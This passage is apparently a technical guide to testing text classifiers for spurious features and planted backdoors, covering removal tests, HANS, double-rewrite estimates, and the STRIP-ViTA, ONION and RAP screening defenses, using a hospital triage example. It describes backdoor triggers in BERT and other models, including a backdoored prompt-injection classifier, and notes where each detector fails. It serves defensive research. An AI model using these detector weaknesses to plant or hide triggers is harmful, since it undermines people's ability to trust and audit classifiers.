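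The measured effect is the shift, Δp = p(after the edit) − p(before the edit), where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the label associated with the feature. A negative shift means the classifier became less confident in that label when the feature was removed. Ravuru and Srivastava confirm a feature if the mean shift is below −0.03 and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. The test is paired because it compares each text with its own edited version, so differences between texts cancel.

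### What the edits confirmed

The table shows five of the ten MNLI features. The mean shifts are for BERT, averaged over three training runs, and the t-values come from one run of each model. A t-value further from zero is stronger evidence.

| Feature | Odds ratio | Mean shift (percentage points) | Edited texts | t, BERT | t, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words (entailment) | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | −4.84 | −4.84 |
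| Negation word in hypothesis (contradiction) | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | −5.75 | −4.24 |
| Hypothesis much longer than premise (neutral) | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | −4.16 | −3.02 |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" (contradiction) | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | −2.81 | −1.38 |
| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis (contradiction) | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | −1.64 | −1.52 |

A negation word in the hypothesis had the lowest odds ratio of the ten features but was one of the best confirmed, while the feature with the highest odds ratio was not confirmed on either model. Although BERT and RoBERTa had learned from the same data, three contradiction features that changed BERT's predictions by 7 to 10 points changed RoBERTa's by less than 3.

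The failure in the last row is weak evidence that neither model uses the feature. Ravuru and Srivastava draw that conclusion, but the feature's mean shift on BERT is almost as large as the shift for negation words. The main difference is that they had 27 edited texts for this feature and 421 for negation words. They calculate that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. Around 120 texts would have given it a good chance. A tester should therefore record "not confirmed" separately from "not used", and report the number of edited texts beside every negative result.

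On film reviews, the procedure confirmed none of the words it found to be strongly associated with the label, such as "terrible" and "superb". Removing them while keeping the review's opinion lowered BERT's probability by only 0.3 to 0.7 points on average. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express what the label measures. The result is a useful sign that the test doesn't confirm every strong association, though it comes from one training run of one model. An edited review that is still negative must contain some other negative expression, so the result shows that BERT does not depend on these particular words, but not that it ignores them.

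When the task was detecting toxic online comments, by contrast, the edits confirmed all ten features on both models. Removing the names of ethnic, religious or racial groups lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 50 points. This is a serious fault, because a comment can mention a group without attacking it. The largest shift, about 67 points, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Many moderators would call an insult good evidence of toxicity, so this feature may not be spurious.

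### HANS

Ravuru and Srivastava also checked their features against HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). HANS targets classifiers that predict entailment because the two sentences share words. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. A classifier that only compares words would predict entailment in both cases.

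McCoy and colleagues targeted three such heuristics. The broadest predicts entailment whenever all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. The second predicts it whenever the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and so wrongly predicts that "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced". The third predicts it whenever the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit within the premise, and so wrongly predicts that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept". For each heuristic, they wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. Four models that did well on MNLI's test data, including BERT, scored nearly 100% where the heuristics work and mostly below 10% where they fail, compared with 50% for guessing. MNLI contains little evidence against the heuristics,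 with 2,158 examples that support the broadest one and only 261 that contradict it.

Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT model scored 52.4% on HANS but averaged only about 5% on the half where the heuristics fail. They then retrained it to rely less on the confirmed features. Their best method used a second, simple model whose only input was the results of the rules. Combining the two models' predictions during training meant that BERT gained little by repeating what the rules already predicted. The method also gave more weight to rare combinations of feature and label. BERT's HANS score rose by 12.58 points to 65.0%, while its MNLI score fell by less than 1.2 points. RoBERTa's HANS score rose by 4.08 points from 74.5%.

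This supports the idea that BERT had been using the features, since weakening them helped specifically in the cases where they mislead. The long search for candidates may not have been necessary, though. With a closely related retraining method, features found by simply counting single words raised BERT's score to 60.5%, compared with 63.8% for features from the full procedure. The single-word result comes from one training run, and the full procedure's results varied a great deal between runs.

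### A paired removal test for Clinic B

The hospital can skip most of these stages because it already suspects a fixed phrase, which it can delete without a language model. Suppose the tester draws 200 notes that contain "Seen in Clinic B", records the probability of "urgent" for each, deletes the phrase and records the probability again. The mean shift in probability is −0.12, and the standard deviation of the 200 paired differences is 0.30.

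The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of notes, 0.30/√200 = 0.021. Dividing the fall by the standard error gives t = 0.12/0.021, or about 5.7, which is far larger than chance would be likely to produce. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 0.08 to 0.16.

For the control edit, the tester deletes text of the same length from a similar place, such as a line with the name of the typing service. If this lowers the probability by 0.02, about 0.10 of the fall from deleting the phrase is due to the phrase itself. To test that figure, the tester subtracts the control's fall from the phrase's fall for each note and runs the t-test on the 200 differences. If their standard deviation is 0.32, the standard error is 0.023 and t is about 4.4. Comparing separate p-values for the phrase and the control would not test whether deleting the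 phrase lowers the probability more than the control edit does.

An average shift as small as 0.12 can come from very different patterns. Every note's score might move a little, or 30 of the 200 scores might fall by 0.80 while the other 170 stay the same, which gives the same average and nearly the same standard deviation. In the second case, the phrase decides the label for 15% of the notes, probably those with unclear symptoms. A tester should therefore look at the individual shifts as well as their mean.

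The choice of notes also affects the result. Nine in ten of the old notes with the phrase were urgent, and a note that describes a heart attack may score 0.99 with or without it. The phrase can raise the score of a routine note more, so urgent and routine notes are worth sampling separately. If some patients have several notes, the tester should use one note per patient, because the t-test assumes that the differences are independent. It is also worth adding the phrase to notes from other clinics, because adding it may change the score by a different amount than removing it does.

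A simpler version of the test works when the system returns only labels. Suppose deleting the phrase changes 26 notes from "urgent" to "routine" and 4 from "routine" to "urgent". If the deletion had no systematic effect, the 30 changes should split about evenly, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 6 in 100,000.

### Edits that change the meaning

A removal test assumes that the correct label stays the same. If an edit weakens the evidence for the label, a good classifier will lower the label's probability, and the tester will wrongly attribute the drop to the feature. Ravuru and Srivastava had a human reviewer check 100 accepted edits, and 94 kept the correct label. Among the 50 from MNLI, the reviewer counted five doubtful cases as failures, such as those where "never" had become "rarely". If one edit in ten weakens a contradiction, and the classifier rightly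 lowers its probability by 0.50 each time, those edits alone produce a mean shift of −0.05, which is past the threshold of −0.03. The doubtful cases were subtle, so the true distortion is probably smaller, but it could matter for the features with the smallest effects.

To address this, people who know the subject can read a sample of the edits without seeing the classifier's predictions. The tester can then recalculate the mean without the edits they find doubtful and check whether the result still holds. For a fixed template phrase, a doctor can confirm in advance that deleting it never affects how urgent a case is.

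A classifier can pass a removal test because it hardly responds to anything. Running a few edits that should change the prediction alongside the test guards against this. In the hospital, changing "no chest pain" to "severe chest pain" should raise the probability of "urgent" a good deal. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) makes such edits by replacing the word that decides the label. "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" becomes a positive review if "boring" becomes "interesting", while "free" should make no difference. When people rewrote reviews in this way, the accuracy of ordinary classifiers dropped by 10% to 37%.

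### Edits that change more than the feature

Deleting words can leave a broken sentence, and a classifier may react to the odd text instead of the missing feature. A control edit accounts for this only if it does similar damage, so if deleting the phrase leaves a fragment, the control should leave one too. The tester can also try a second kind of edit, such as replacing "Clinic B" with the name of a clinic that has no link to urgency. If deletion and replacement shift the classifier's output similarly, awkward wording probably doesn't explain the shift.

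Language models cause the opposite problem, because they tend to tidy up whatever they rewrite. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors, even though they had told it to change only the feature being tested. A film review that began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" scored −7.6, but −5.6 after a rewrite that should have affected only the first letter.

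Their remedy is to have the language model rewrite the text twice, first to remove the feature and then to put it back. The tester compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, because the language model has tidied both. Suppose a badly typed note from Clinic B has a probability of 0.80, the rewrite without the phrase has 0.74, and the second rewrite, with the phrase restored, has 0.86. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the phrase adds 0.06. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.12. The first comparison hid half the effect because tidying the note had raised its probability.

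Reber and colleagues tested this on a feature whose true effect should be close to zero: whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that did, and then estimated how much beginning with a vowel affected the score. The estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero as they added more errors, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero. They also measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier. Both estimates were close to zero, but only the one from double rewrites stayed steady when they changed the mix of reviews.

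Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature. It may also work in other cases, but without that guarantee. The second condition will often fail for confident predictions, because a probability already near 0 or 1 can't move much further in that direction. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60. When the feature is a fixed phrase, deleting it avoids the unwanted changes altogether.

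### Several features removed at once

The edit to the Nepal example removed four features at once, and Ravuru and Srivastava normally removed all the features they found in a text together. This method attributes the whole change in the prediction to each feature. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the result is only an upper limit on what any one feature contributes. The limit holds if all the features push the prediction the same way. If one pushes against the others, removing them together can hide an effect.

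In the online comments, removing interjections along with other features lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 points. When an edit removed only the interjections, the effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.068). Leaving that feature out of the later retraining gave slightly better results on the group of comments the classifier handled worst, but the difference was well within the variation between runs.

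The tester can remove each feature alone and then all of them together, and report both results. Removing one feature shows what it contributes while the rest are present. Removing them all together is also necessary because, when features are redundant, removing only one may barely change the classifier's output even if the classifier uses it.

### Language models as judges of edits

A language model that writes hundreds of edits may approve its own mistakes if it also checks whether they kept the correct label. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 judge models with 90 human participants on edits written by five language models. Judges from a different model family that had no extra training on the task came closest to the human answers, and were the best match about twice as often as the worst. Independent judges with extra training were generally the most accurate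 on ordinary texts, but they were the worst match about twice as often as the best, so a high test score is a poor reason to choose a judge.

Even the best judge differed from the human results by 22.78% on average, though the participants agreed only moderately with one another. The edits in that experiment were meant to reverse the label, but many did so only partly, which makes them hard to judge. Edits that don't change the label may be easier to judge.

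Ravuru and Srivastava followed most of this advice. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B come from different companies, and Qwen3-32B was not given the intended label. It matched the majority's label on 80.3% of 1,350 sentence pairs chosen because people disagree about them. The human check of 100 edits is more relevant because it covered the kind of edits the test used, but it relied on one reviewer. A hospital should have at least two clinicians label a sample independently. It should never use the classifier under test to decide whether an edit kept its label, because a classifier that depends on the phrase will reject the edits that expose the fault.

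## Screening single texts by replacing most of their words

A tester can look for triggers that nobody has thought of by running a stability test on each text as it arrives. The idea comes from image recognition. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a network to read handwritten digits and planted a backdoor that made it read any digit with a small square in the bottom-right corner as a 7. They then superimposed other digits on the picture. The network's answers for an ordinary 8 varied with the digit on top, but it always read an 8 with the square as a 7. Superimposing one text on another makes no sense, so STRIP-ViTA, Gao and colleagues' extension of the method to text and sound, replaces words in the text instead.

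### How STRIP-ViTA scores a text

1. Make 100 copies of the incoming text.
2. For each copy, draw a random text from a held-out collection and rank its words by TF-IDF.
3. Pick 70% of the copy's words at random and replace them with the highest-ranked words from the drawn text.
4. Classify every copy and calculate the entropy of its class probabilities.
5. Average the 100 entropies, and flag the text if the average is at or below a threshold.

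TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) is high for words that occur often in one text but in few others. A common version multiplies the word's count in the text by the logarithm of the total number of texts divided by the number that contain the word. If "warfarin" occurs twice in a note and 100 of the hospital's 10,000 notes contain it, its score is 2 × log₁₀(100) = 4. "The" would score close to zero because nearly every note contains it. Inserting more copies of "the" would barely affect a classifier's output, whereas words like "warfarin" add information that could change it.

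Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For copy n, it is

H_n = −Σ y_i log₂ y_i,

where y_i is the probability of class i and the sum runs over all classes. The text's score is the average over the N copies, H = (H_1 + … + H_N)/N. With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 1 bit, which is the maximum. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47 bits, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.08. With ten classes, the maximum is 3.3 bits.

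The tester sets the threshold using only clean texts, so they do not need an example of a triggered text. If the tester scores 2,000 clean texts, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is the 20th lowest score, and for 3% it is the 60th lowest. The tester has to recalculate the threshold whenever the classifier or the method of replacing words changes.

Gao and colleagues refined the method for tasks with only two labels. In a balanced collection, half of the held-out texts have the same label as the incoming text. A positive review filled with words from another positive review is still positive, so a confident prediction for it does not indicate a trigger. The refined method first classifies the incoming text, then takes replacement words only from texts with the opposite label. On film reviews, this raised the threshold for 3% false alarms from 0.18 to 0.29 bits, because the classifier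 became less certain about scrambled clean reviews.

### Results on film reviews and complaints

Gao and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, with two labels, and on complaints about financial products, with ten. For both, they used an LSTM, a network that processes a text word by word. For the complaints, they also used a CNN, which looks for patterns in short runs of words. The trigger for film reviews was seven unrelated words, including "jerky", "radiant" and "tents", each at its own fixed position in a 100-word text. The trigger for complaints had ten words, some misspelt. The backdoors barely changed the classifiers' accuracy on clean texts, and the triggers worked at least 99.5% of the time.

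The table gives the miss rate at four false-alarm rates.

| Texts and classifier | 5% false alarms | 3% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM, replacement words from both labels | 6.5% | 10.3% | 24.0% | 32.6% |
| Film reviews, LSTM, replacement words from the opposite label | 0.65% | 2.05% | 7.1% | 19.9% |
| Complaints, LSTM | 1.3% | 3.5% | 19.6% | 36.9% |
| Complaints, CNN | 0.05% | 0.15% | 6.1% | 13.1% |

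With the false alarm rate set at 3%, drawing the replacement words from texts with the opposite label cut the misses on film reviews by four fifths. The miss rates in the last three rows of the table average 1.9% at that setting. The paper's abstract reports an average of 1.1% for text, a figure that excludes the LSTM on the complaints dataset.

The miss rate rises steeply when the tester allows fewer false alarms. For the LSTM on complaints, lowering the false alarm rate from 3% to 1% raises the misses from about one triggered text in 29 to one in five. A few clean complaints with extremely low entropy may explain this, because they pull the threshold down. They had this effect when Gao and colleagues planted ten triggers in one complaints classifier, each for a different label. At the two strictest settings, the method missed a large share of texts with some of the triggers, but at 5% false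 alarms it missed fewer than 3% for every trigger. The researchers suggest using a larger clean sample, since such complaints are rare. That would help if the first sample happened to contain too many of them, but not if they really make up 1% of the complaints.

A hundred copies also require a hundred extra predictions per text. Gao and colleagues found that 20 copies were enough for both collections, because the spread of the clean scores hardly changed beyond that number. With 20 copies, checking a film review took 49 milliseconds instead of the usual 12, and checking a complaint took 118 instead of 84. The extra time is negligible for small classifiers running on the hospital's own computers, but a hospital that pays a supplier for every query to a large language model would pay about 21 times as much.

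### How often the trigger survives

Replacing words can delete the trigger entirely, whereas in the image version the overlaid picture only dims the trigger square in the corner. If the method replaces each word with probability 0.7, at least one word of a k-word trigger survives in a fraction 1 − 0.7^k of the copies, and the whole trigger survives in a fraction 0.3^k.

| Words in the trigger | At least one survives | All survive |
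|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% |
| 4 | 76% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 92% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 97% | under 0.001% |

For film reviews, each copy kept about two of the seven trigger words on average, and almost no copies kept all seven. The method still caught 98% of the triggered reviews with a 3% false alarm rate, so one or two of the words must usually have been enough to set off the backdoor.

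A one-word trigger is much harder to catch than a seven-word one. Suppose copies containing a trigger word have an entropy of 0.05 bits and the others average 0.60. A text with a seven-word trigger scores 0.92 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.60 = 0.09, below the threshold of 0.29. A text with a one-word trigger scores 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.44 and passes as clean.

Gao and colleagues varied the length of the trigger on the complaints from one word to 15 and found that the miss rate fell as the trigger got longer. The one-word trigger worked on only 70% of texts, compared with at least 97% for every longer trigger, so some of the missed texts kept their correct label and were harmless. The researchers argue that an attacker who tries to evade detection has to give up much of the attack's strength, which seems right for their LSTM.

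The template phrase "Seen in Clinic B" has four words, and all four survive in fewer than one copy in a hundred (last column of the table). If the classifier reacts only to the complete phrase, word-by-word replacement will almost always destroy the feature the tester wants to detect. Replacing whole sentences would keep the phrase intact in 30% of copies, but a short note may not have enough sentences for this to work.

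Some triggers work only on texts from a particular class. An attacker might plant a phrase that changes the label from "urgent" to "routine" in notes about chest pain and does nothing elsewhere. Replacing most of the note's words would remove the mention of chest pain, so the phrase would have no effect and the screening would miss it. Gao and colleagues describe such class-specific triggers as an open challenge.

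### Results on BERT

The classifiers in these experiments predate the transformer, the network design behind BERT and today's language models. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, tested the method on BERT with 20 copies per text, to compare it with their own method, which inserts one word instead of replacing many. They used three attacks, each with a single trigger inserted into the text. One used a rare letter combination such as "mb". Another also used a rare word but changed only that word's embedding in the model. The third used an ordinary sentence, for instance about having seen the film with friends last weekend. All three attacks worked on more than 95% of texts, so an attacker can use a one-word trigger on BERT without making the attack less effective.

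The table gives the share of triggered texts that STRIP-ViTA's word-replacement test missed, with the threshold set for 1% false alarms.

| Texts | Average length in words | Rare word | Rare word, embedding only | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 229 | 3.9% | 1.1% | 27.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 135 | 31.4% | 48.0% | 31.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 78 | 5.1% | 23.0% | 1.4% |
| Online comments | 64 | 72.8% | 68.8% | 82.8% |
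| Tweets | 17 | 10.7% | 87.9% | 29.9% |

The results for reviews are uneven, and those for toxic comments and tweets are mostly poor. Accepting more false alarms helps only in some cases. With a 5% false alarm rate, the miss rate for the rare word in online comments falls to 37%, but the worst miss rate for tweets falls only to 81%.

Even these figures overstate how well the method works in practice, because Yang and colleagues tried replacing between 5% and 90% of the words and reported the best result for each attack and each collection. The best share of words to replace ranged from 5% to 70%. A tester who does not know the attack cannot choose the share this way, and a share that works for one trigger may miss another.

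The researchers attribute the failures to the loss of the trigger, since the method often replaces a lone trigger word along with the other words. This fits the results for online comments, where replacing 70% of the words worked best for one-word triggers, so the trigger survived in only about 30% of the copies. It also fits the results for trigger sentences. The one for film reviews had 14 words, and replacing 5% of the words worked best there, which leaves all 14 in place in about half of the copies.

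Trigger loss does not explain the poor results on tweets, however. The best share of words to replace was again 5%, so a one-word trigger survived in about 95% of the copies, yet the method missed 88% of the triggered tweets in one attack. In a 17-word tweet, 5% is about one word, so a clean tweet probably changes so little that its prediction is as stable as that of a triggered one. Replacing more words would disturb the clean tweets but also remove the trigger more often. For very short texts, there may be no share that works against every attack. Many hospital texts, such as a line from a triage nurse, are about as short as a tweet.

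The method assumes that a trigger keeps the prediction fixed when the words around it are replaced, and this holds for BERT. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues inserted the trigger word "cf" into texts of 200 random words, and the backdoored classifiers gave these texts the attacker's label more than 99% of the time. The difficulty is replacing the rest of the text without also replacing the trigger.

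The method also did badly when the user had trained the model further, which is how many organisations adapt a downloaded model. Yang and colleagues planted backdoors in models for Yelp reviews and then trained the models further on clean film reviews. The triggers still worked on at least 96% of texts. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the method missed 46% of texts with two trigger words and 58% of texts with a trigger sentence.

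### Confidence is not the same as agreement

STRIP-ViTA is supposed to detect predictions that stay the same across the copies, but its formula averages the entropy of each copy's prediction and never compares one copy's prediction with another's. Suppose the classifier labels half of a note's copies "urgent" with a probability of 0.97 and the other half "routine" with a probability of 0.97. The labels are evenly split, so the entropy of the label votes is 1 bit. But each copy's prediction has an entropy of only 0.19 bits, so the average is also 0.19 bits.

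| Predictions for the copies | Average entropy (the score) | Entropy of the label votes |
|---|---|---|
| Half "urgent" at 0.97, half "routine" at 0.97 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| All "urgent" at 0.99 | 0.08 | 0 |
| All "urgent" at 0.60 | 0.97 | 0 |

The first note is clean by the method's logic, but it would be flagged at every threshold that Gao and colleagues used with the opposite-label refinement on film reviews, including the strictest, 0.21. The note in the last row would pass, although its label never changes.

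The score misses how much the copies disagree. To measure this, the tester can average the class probabilities over all the copies, take the entropy of that average, and subtract the score. In the first row, the average is 0.5 for each label, which gives 1 bit, and subtracting the score of 0.19 leaves 0.81 bits. In the other two rows, the disagreement is zero. This needs no extra queries, since the tester already has the probabilities. A tester who sees only labels has to count votes and so avoids the problem.

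Setting the threshold on the classifier's own clean texts solves part of the problem. If the classifier is overconfident about everything, its clean scores are all low and so is the threshold, so the test flags no more clean texts than the tester intended. But the gap between clean and triggered texts shrinks, in this example from a full bit to 0.11 bits (0.19 versus 0.08), and more triggered texts will go undetected.

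Later work has mostly kept the averaged score. Yang and colleagues used it on BERT. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) presents another defence for text classifiers and also compares it with an entropy score calculated from the copies' output probabilities.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports a case in which the method ranked every clean classifier as more suspicious than every backdoored one. The classifiers were versions of Qwen 2.5, a small language model, trained to recognise prompt injections, which are texts that try to make a chatbot ignore its instructions. Some had a backdoor, so that a reference to a particular internet standard at the start of a text could make them classify an injection as benign. Lelle added random harmless text to the end of injections with this trigger and measured the average entropy of the predictions. It was between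 0.09 and 0.26 for the three clean classifiers, and between 0.48 and 0.53 for the three with a backdoor. Because the method treats low entropy as suspicious, its AUROC was 0.

Lelle explains that the clean classifiers confidently called every text an injection, while in the others the trigger and the added text had opposing effects on the prediction. This shows that a confident clean classifier can look triggered, but two features of the experiment make it a weak test of STRIP-ViTA. Adding a harmless sentence to the end of an injection leaves the whole injection in place, so the clean classifiers were right not to change their answer. The backdoors also seem to have been too weak to keep predictions fixed. In the paper's main experiment, classifiers trained with the same number of poisoned examples gave the attacker's label to only 31% of triggered injections on average, although Lelle calls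 the backdoors fully effective. Lelle's advice to check the direction of the score for each new task and model is still sound.

*Probe before You Talk* (2025) also added text instead of replacing words. It studies language models with a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The scores of clean and triggered requests overlapped too much for the test to separate them. This result is only indirect evidence about classifiers, because refusing a request is a different task from choosing a label, and because the paper describes the original score as a distance between the predictions before and after perturbation, whereas STRIP-ViTA uses an entropy formula.

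### When a stable prediction is correct

A more basic problem is that even a perfect measure of agreement might not distinguish a trigger from a relevant word that is repeated. Suppose a scan report uses the word "metastatic" four times because the patient's cancer has spread to several organs. After the method replaces 70% of the words, at least one "metastatic" survives in 76% of the copies. A good classifier may well call most of those copies urgent, just as a doctor who found the word in a garbled report would want to see the original. The report then gets a low score, as a note with a four-word trigger would.

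A stable prediction therefore shows that a few words dominate the classifier's decision, but not that those words are spurious. This matters less for film reviews, where sentiment usually comes from many words and few of them determine the label alone. In medical notes, a single diagnosis or drug name often legitimately determines the label. If the calibration set contains many such notes, the threshold drops and triggered notes pass, but if it contains few, the test will later flag a large share of the legitimate notes that depend on a single term.

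The tester can start with the existing scrambled copies to find out which words kept the prediction stable. For each word in the original note, the tester can compare the average prediction for the copies that kept it with the average for those that lost it. This is close to what LIME does, so it works well for a single dominant word but can overlook a trigger of seven interchangeable words.

For such triggers, it is better to look at the copies whose label changed. If any surviving trigger word is enough to keep the label unchanged, those copies must have lost all seven trigger words. Suppose that eight of the 100 copies of a 100-word note changed their label. An ordinary word is missing from all eight with a probability of 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so only five or six of the 93 ordinary words will be missing from all of them by chance. The words missing from all eight copies therefore form a list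 of about a dozen that includes the whole trigger.

A doctor reading the list would accept "metastatic" as a reason to call a report urgent, but not "tents". The tester can then run a removal test on "tents".

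## Screening single texts by removing, inserting or quoting words

STRIP-ViTA needs 20 or more extra predictions for every text, and it often deletes the trigger because it replaces most of the words. Of three later tests, ONION removes one word at a time, RAP inserts a single word, and BBCaL makes a short series of increasingly strong changes and records only the labels. A language-model classifier can also give a reason for its answer, and *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) tests whether that reason draws on the text.

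### ONION: removing each word in turn

When an attacker inserts a word into a sentence, the sentence usually reads oddly. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) finds the odd word with a language model, which calculates how probable each word is in its context. Perplexity summarises these probabilities for a whole text, and is higher for odd text than for fluent text. A perplexity of 50 means that the words were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely options.

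1. Calculate the perplexity p₀ of the full text with GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019.
2. For each word i, calculate the perplexity p_i of the text without that word.
3. Give each word the suspicion score f_i = p₀ − p_i.
4. Delete every word whose score is above a threshold, then classify what is left.

The first three steps don't involve the classifier, so ONION works with any system, including one that returns only labels. Qi and colleagues, who published the method in November 2021, use clean texts to find the lowest threshold that doesn't harm accuracy. Without clean texts, they suggest a threshold of zero.

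In the sentence "Nicely serves as an examination of a society mn in transition", the trigger "mn" scored 148.78. Another trigger, "mb", scored 86.88 in a different sentence. But "soccer" scored 86.90 in an ordinary sentence about a film's "soccer action", so any threshold that deleted "mb" would also have deleted "soccer". ONION deleted an average of 0.63 ordinary words from each clean film-review sentence, although 71% of the sentences lost none.

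These mistakes do little harm, because ONION deletes the word and the classifier still labels the text. Qi and colleagues tested ONION against five attacks, using LSTM and BERT classifiers on film reviews, tweets and news. The share of triggered texts that got the attacker's label fell by 56 percentage points on average, while accuracy on clean texts fell by only 0.99 points. In one of the attacks on BERT, ONION deleted the trigger from 690 of 912 film reviews. The attack then worked on 18% of those 690 reviews, and on all 222 reviews where the trigger remained.

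ONION works less well when the trigger is a whole sentence. The average fall was 38 points for sentences like "I watched this 3D movie", compared with 62 for word triggers. Each word of such a sentence fits its neighbours, so removing one can make the text less fluent instead of more. Yang and colleagues tested ONION on BERT with the threshold set for 1% false alarms and found a larger gap. The table gives the share of triggered texts that ONION missed.

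| Texts | Rare word | Rare word, embedding only | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.7% | 6.6% | 99.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.5% | 3.6% | 99.5% |
| Amazon reviews | 4.8% | 5.4% | 100% |
| Online comments | 27.7% | 27.2% | 98.7% |
| Tweets | 52.2% | 55.9% | 93.6% |

The stricter threshold probably explains much of the difference between the two papers' results on sentences, but the results for rare words in comments and tweets are weak because ONION deletes swear words, which are also rare, along with the trigger. An offensive comment without its swear words may then be classified as inoffensive. ONION could also delete drug names and abbreviations from a hospital note.

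When a trigger is a sentence structure or a writing style, there is no odd word to delete. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that ONION works poorly against such triggers, and also against attacks that replace words instead of inserting them. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) describes ONION as effective against inserted triggers and weak against syntactic ones. ONION would also fail to remove "Seen in Clinic B", because the phrase is fluent.

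Some researchers use ONION to flag texts instead of cleaning them. *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, for example, treats a large change in perplexity as a sign that the whole text is suspicious. The threshold matters much more for flagging than for cleaning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, used ONION with a threshold of zero to filter two collections of training texts for translation. It caught every text with a rare-word trigger, but it also flagged 76.5% of the clean texts in one collection and 85.4% in the other. Most sentences evidently contain at least one word whose removal slightly lowers the perplexity. Deleting that word may do no harm, but screening is of little use if it sends about four fifths of the clean texts to a human reviewer.

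ONION is also slow on long texts. A 229-word review takes 230 perplexity calculations, and Yang and colleagues estimate that each takes about as much computation as one BERT prediction. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) measured an average of 1.52 seconds per text. It also reports that ONION could not stop the attacks on long film reviews at all. Yang and colleagues, however, found that ONION caught more than 90% of rare-word triggers in the same collection, so its performance on long texts seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

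### RAP: inserting one tuned word

Yang and colleagues published RAP (robustness-aware perturbations) at the same conference as ONION. RAP keeps the whole text, including any trigger, and adds one word that should lower the classifier's confidence. If the confidence hardly drops, something in the text may be keeping it high.

An ordinary word would not lower the classifier's confidence reliably enough, so the tester changes the embedding of a rare word, such as "cf", until that word does. All the other weights stay the same, so the classifier's behaviour on texts without that word does not change.

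The tester also has to choose a label to protect, usually the one an attacker would want. In the hospital this might be "routine", because an attacker could use it to hide an emergency. If x is a clean text with the protected label, p(x) is the probability of that label, and x + t is the text with the special word at the front, the fall in probability is

δ = p(x) − p(x + t).

The tester adjusts the embedding to make the following penalty as small as possible, averaged over the clean texts:

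λ · max(0, c_low − δ) + max(0, δ − c_up).

c_low and c_up are the smallest and largest falls the tester wants, and λ (normally 1) sets the weight of the first part. If the limits are 0.1 and 0.3, a fall of 0.20 carries no penalty, a fall of 0.04 carries 0.06, and a fall of 0.45 carries 0.15. The upper limit excludes very strong words, which would also lower the probability for triggered texts and remove the difference between the two groups.

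Once the special word is ready, the tester records the drop in probability it causes for each clean text. For a 1% false alarm rate, the tester sets the threshold at the 1st percentile of these drops. Suppose the threshold is 0.08, and an emergency note containing a trigger gets a probability of 0.99 for "routine". Adding the special word at the front lowers the probability to 0.98. This drop of 0.01 is below the threshold, so the tester flags the note. Screening each text takes only two predictions.

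Yang and colleagues attribute the stability of triggered texts to how an attacker trains a backdoor. The attacker puts the trigger into many texts that belong under other labels and trains the model to give them all the attacker's chosen label, so the model learns to ignore everything around the trigger, including strong evidence for a different label. One extra word is a small change by comparison. For tasks with two labels, they also prove that a suitable word exists if the trigger works on every text and a small enough change to the input can lower the model's confidence on every clean text.

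RAP did much better than ONION on BERT. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it missed at most 1.4% of triggered texts in 14 of 15 experiments, including all five with a trigger sentence. The exception was the embedding-only attack on online comments, where it missed 9.7%. RAP still detected most triggered texts after the user had trained the model further on clean data, missing between 0% and 8.9% in six such experiments. For models first trained on Yelp reviews and then on film reviews, it missed 0.6% of texts with two trigger words and 2.2% of those with a trigger sentence.

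Yang and colleagues argue that the same reasoning should apply to triggers that vary from text to text, but they tested only fixed words and sentences. It is still unclear whether RAP can detect a writing style used as a trigger. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the test could train a model to evade it.

The main practical obstacle to using RAP is that the tester needs class probabilities and must be able to edit the model's embeddings. A hospital can therefore use it on a model it has downloaded, but not on a supplier's model that it can only query. RAP also fails to detect a common spurious feature such as "Seen in Clinic B", because the calibration notes contain the phrase and the tuning makes the special word lower the model's confidence on those notes too.

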